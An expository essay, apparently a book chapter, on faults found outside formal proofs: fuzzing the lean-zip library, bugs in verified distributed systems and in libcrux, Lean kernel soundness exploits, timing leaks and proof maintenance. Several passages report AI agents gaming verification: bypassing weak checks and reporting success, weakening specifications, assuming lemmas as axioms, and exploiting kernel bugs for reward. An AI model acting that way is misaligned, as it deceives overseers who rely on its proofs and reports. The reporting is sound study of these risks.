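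## Faults found outside the proof

DeepMind put two old bugs back into Signal's code to see whether its specifications excluded them. Another way to test a verified program is to attack it without looking at the proof. In the spring of 2026 a researcher did this to lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

One of lean-zip's main theorems concerns a round trip. For any data smaller than 1 GB and any compression level:

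decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the researcher removed all the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, because an agent that knew about the proofs might give up early. The researcher also removed an optional link to zlib, the standard C compression library, so that any bug would be in lean-zip's own code or in what it runs on. A Claude agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, such as the code that opens ZIP archives. It also used tools that detect invalid memory accesses, and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

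In 105,823,818 runs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two other faults, both stemming from the field in a ZIP file that gives the size of the compressed data. lean-zip used this number without checking it against the size of the file, much as OpenSSL used the length in a heartbeat request without checking it.

The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates *n* + 24 bytes, including a 24-byte header. It computes this sum in 64 bits, so a total above 2⁶⁴ − 1 wraps around. If a file gives *n* as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime allocates only 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then copies the file's contents into that space. A 156-byte file is enough to cause this heap overflow. Lean's proofs rely on the runtime working correctly, so this fault counts as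 a wrong assumption about the environment.

The other fault occurs when the file gives a slightly smaller false size. If that size is several exabytes, the sum doesn't wrap, and the program crashes trying to allocate more memory than the computer has. An attacker could use this to shut down a service that opens uploaded archives. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the given size first. Here the specification omitted a property, since nobody had stated any theorem about the archive reader. Even a theorem that the reader extracts the right files might not have ruled out the crash, because contracts rarely limit how much memory a program uses.

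Lean's developers fixed the overflow on 14 April 2026. According to the release notes for version 4.29.1 (Lean, 2026), an oversized request now causes an out-of-memory error. The developers made the same change to version 4.28 that day. This stops the memory corruption, but lean-zip still has to check the size itself to avoid crashing on a file that triggers such a request.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, and Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, called the code "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". But the proofs don't fully explain the result. The archive reader had no theorems and no memory errors of its own, which suggests that much of the safety comes from the Lean language. The round-trip theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed, while an attacker can send anything. The fuzzing was set up to detect crashes, so it would have missed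 the wrong output that the theorem rules out. Fuzzing an unverified Lean library in the same way would show how much the proofs added.

### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Faults had turned up at the edges of proofs long before agents wrote any. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16:

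| Location | Bugs | Example | Kind of incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out a request twice | Weak postcondition |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed | Wrong assumption about the environment |
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one | Wrong assumption about the environment |

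One of the bugs in the connecting code was a security flaw. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't escape them in a client's data. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first, causing later requests to return the wrong values.

The bug in IronFleet's build tool could have invalidated any proof. The tool stopped reading Dafny's output once it found the message giving the number of errors. If the prover had crashed, that message still gave zero errors, and the crash warning came after it. The download also included incompatible library files that made the prover crash. Together, these faults made the tool accept every program, including one that asserted "false".

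Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, which are the hard part of such systems and the part the proofs covered. In a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users, but their explanation for the difference is convincing. A verified component can fail only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching one that hides it, whereas a single bug in the unverified connecting code can cause a failure.

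The developers confirmed all the problems that the researchers reported. However, IronFleet's team did not consider the duplicate requests a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't require each request to be carried out exactly once, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. The connecting code, specifications and tool scripts usually came to only a few hundred lines, so testing them takes little work compared with testing everything. A testing kit that concentrates on them detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

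### Wrong specifications in a cryptographic library

A dispute in 2026 concerned libcrux, a Rust library from Cryspen, the company behind the proofs for Signal's SPQR ratchet. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs. For example, hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter. In release builds, the counter silently wrapped around to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library reused nonces, as in KRACK.

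The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains one in ML-KEM, a post-quantum algorithm for agreeing on a key. ML-KEM rounds numbers to *d* bits to save space, and later scales them back up:

Decompress(*y*) = round(*q* · *y* / 2^*d*), where *q* = 3329

To round a whole-number division, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. The divisor here is 2^*d*, but the specification added 1664, which is half of *q* rounded down. The author had apparently copied the number from the compression function, where the divisor is *q*. With *d* = 1, the specification turned 0 into 832 instead of 0.

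The Rust code was correct, so a proof that it met this faulty specification should have failed. But the build settings made the prover accept the relevant module without checking it. They did the same for another module, which contained a lemma that every 12-bit number fits in one bit. Cryspen's status page listed both modules as fully proved.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had published a reply to earlier criticism on the same day, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He stated that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that the project documents which modules have proofs. He described a similar pattern in HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code.

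Bhargavan also wrote that all the code must be verified before any change joins the library. Symbolic Software found no automated run that switched on the slow modules. Both statements can be true if "verified" covers modules that the prover skips, but few readers would take the word that way. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and attributes the differences between the projects to how well each one runs its proofs, documents them and explains their scope.

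Running every proof would have exposed the mismatch between the Rust code and the specification. Testing the specification against the published standard would have caught it too, since 0 should decompress to 0. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes a bug that both proof and testing found in the new hashing code of Microsoft's SymCrypt. The code wrote some output bytes in the wrong place if an earlier call had stopped partway through an eight-byte block. The people proving the code found the bug, and SymCrypt's engineers found it independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

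### When the proof checker is wrong

Everything proved in Lean depends on its kernel rejecting false proofs. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that in July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it and reported that it used no axioms.

The proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. In Lean, a projection takes one field from a structure, such as the *x* coordinate of a point. Inside certain nested definitions, the kernel didn't check that the value was the structure that the projection named. The forger combined this gap with a collision between two hashes (short codes that stand in for longer expressions) to make the kernel treat one type of value as another, which produced a contradiction. Brossard used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1.

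The attack requires running the forger's code inside Lean, which happens whenever someone builds a project containing it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, submitted a fix on the day another developer traced the bug. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists all releases before 4.32.2 as affected. De Moura expects more cases, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". That is a serious concern for systems that reward an agent for each accepted proof. A check for invented axioms, like CryptoProver's, would not have caught this forgery.

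Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an apparent proof that exposed a different weakness. For a position far beyond the end of a text, Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could prove both of these contradictory results, the first by ordinary evaluation and the second with the command that settles a question by running compiled code. The kernel was sound, and Lean listed an extra axiom that would alert a careful reader. *Vero*'s ban on the command guards against this.

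Trail of Bits calls for more independent kernels to recheck proofs. That would help only if the kernels don't share a mistake. The forged Collatz proof also passed Nanoda, a separately written checker.

### Correct answers that leak through timing

CryptoProver's proofs of functional correctness left out timing, which can reveal a whole secret. Suppose a server compares a client's guess with a secret 16-byte code:

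```
Check(secret, guess)
    for i from 0 to 15:
        if secret[i] ≠ guess[i]: return false
    return true          postcondition: result = (secret = guess)
```

`Check` takes slightly longer when the first byte of the guess is correct. An attacker who can measure the difference tries up to 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest, and does the same for each remaining byte. Finding the whole code takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

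To rule this out, a specification must describe what the attacker can observe. Let L(*s*, *g*) be the sequence of branches the program takes and memory addresses it uses for secret *s* and guess *g*. The program is "constant-time" if L(*s*, *g*) = L(*s*′, *g*) for every guess and any two secrets. Like Echo's confidentiality property, this property compares two runs. `Check` is not constant-time because it leaves the loop at different points for different secrets. A version that always compares all 16 bytes before answering would be.

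A proof that source code is constant-time may not hold for the executable. Bhargavan explains that compilers sometimes turn carefully written constant-time code into code that branches on secrets. libcrux therefore offers no formal guarantee against side channels in the compiled program. Proving the machine code avoids this problem, but only if someone states the timing property.

The definition of L also relies on a model of the hardware. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, so L must also include the numbers being divided. In late 2023, researchers found a timing flaw of this kind, which they named KyberSlash, in the reference code for Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own version of Kyber had the same flaw.

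### The dispute over false confidence

These faults matter more if companies are about to verify software on a large scale. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of &Truth, argues that they can, telling Metz that AI has proved major open conjectures in mathematics and that the same formal methods apply to software. Anthropic considers the standard defences insufficient because AI can now find and exploit bugs easily, and says proofs no longer need the years of expert labour that made them impractical. Ilya Sergey, &Truth's chief scientist, compares verification to the calculations engineers make before building a bridge, according to Inc. Russia.

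June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications as well. In 2009 Klein defended the seL4 proof partly by arguing that people could reason about seL4's specification more easily than its code. That argument is weaker if no person has thought the specification through.

Claims of verification also tend to broaden as people repeat them. Inc. Russia describes CryptoProver's half-day, $500 run as a verification of Signal's protocol, but the run covered only one library of elliptic-curve arithmetic that Signal uses.

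Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, objects that proofs don't protect against hardware failures or user mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further faults in the code. He hasn't given details of those faults, and Lazarus (2026), in *Startup Antithesis turns years of real-world chaos into hours of simulated mayhem*, shows that the company's business depends on the value of testing. (&Truth, which has raised $70 million, has an equal interest in the value of proofs.)

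In its account of bugs in Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement, Antithesis considers a formal specification a great starting point, but argues that a proof about a design doesn't cover the code that programmers then write, and that specifications are rarely complete. Proofs about source code or executables do cover the code, but their specifications can still be incomplete, as with lean-zip's archive reader.

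Evidence about AI-written specifications gives both sides some support:

- *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) describes a session in which Claude kept producing obvious invariants when asked for a liveness property, meaning a guarantee that something eventually happens. Without one, a protocol that never chooses a leader can pass as correct. The article dates from March 2026 and allows that it could be obsolete by June.
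- In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an agent wrote cryptographic code in SPARK. Some defects got past the prover and came to light only through tests with known answers, trials with other software, or human review of the specifications. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success.
- *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), which Sergey announced on his own website, finds that testing with generated inputs is better than symbolic methods at exposing problems in AI-written Lean specifications. Even a leading advocate of verification therefore expects such specifications to need testing.

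Barrett's claim that proofs can scale is compatible with Proofcraft's warning, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to decide what to prove. The advocates have strong evidence about proofs, and the warning is well supported where it concerns specifications. But "false confidence" is also a claim about how people behave, and none of these critics has measured whether teams test less once their code has a proof. Even a partial AI-written specification is better than none, as long as its users know what it omits and keep testing the rest.

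### Keeping proofs working

Proofs also need maintenance when the code or the prover changes. Bhargavan calls them "living artifacts" because a modified program loses its guarantee until someone proves it again. The delay can discourage changes. Inc. Russia reports that Apple's specialists are cautious about updating the company's verified cryptographic library because the audits take so long.

Agents seem to be good at maintaining proofs. With a few hints, an agent took about an hour to repair Ochem's seven-year-old SPARK proof, which the latest prover no longer accepted. He then asked it to make the proof easier to check, and it cut the time limit for each step from 600 seconds to 120. The conditions were favourable, because the code already contained its specifications and many of the assertions that explained why they held, and the agent had Ochem's original article about the proof. The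 agent spent most of the hour running the prover, which he considers much cheaper than running a large language model.

Microsoft's SymCrypt engineers keep rewriting their code to use new processor instructions, which makes it harder to keep the proofs matched to the code. Lean FRO reports that the proofs adapt to these rewrites, and quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

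*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes a less encouraging experiment in building a new program this way, at the software consultancy Tweag. Spiwack wrote only the specifications and a few types for a small SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. An agent wrote the rest of the code and all the proofs in Rocq. When Spiwack changed the program, the agent updated the proofs to match, which he found a great relief. When it concluded that a statement could not be proved, it offered counterexamples that helped him find his mistake.

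Writing the specifications was still hard. The solver's main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack got it wrong at first. The parts that read input and handle commands had no natural specification. Even a complete specification of the output didn't determine how the program computed it, so he had to read the code carefully to catch slow or badly designed parts.

The agent also altered specifications, assumed lemmas as axioms, and once copied the entire program to avoid proving a revised version correct. Altered specifications are a risk during maintenance because some statements have to change along with the code, and a weakened one is easy to miss among thousands of lines of new proof. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place where any change stands out.

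He estimates that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code, and he often used up his weekly AI allowance in under two days. The project went much faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand, but no faster than writing just the program by hand. This was one person's experience with one small program, but he considers the evidence strong that proofs are getting cheaper.

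By the end, the proofs filled a file of more than 7,000 lines that Spiwack no longer understood. When the agent was slow, he couldn't tell whether it was lost or the proof was badly organised. People who write proofs by hand notice a bad design because it makes their own work painful, and then they fix it. When an agent writes the proofs, a bad design still makes the work harder, but nobody experiences the difficulty that would prompt them to fix it.
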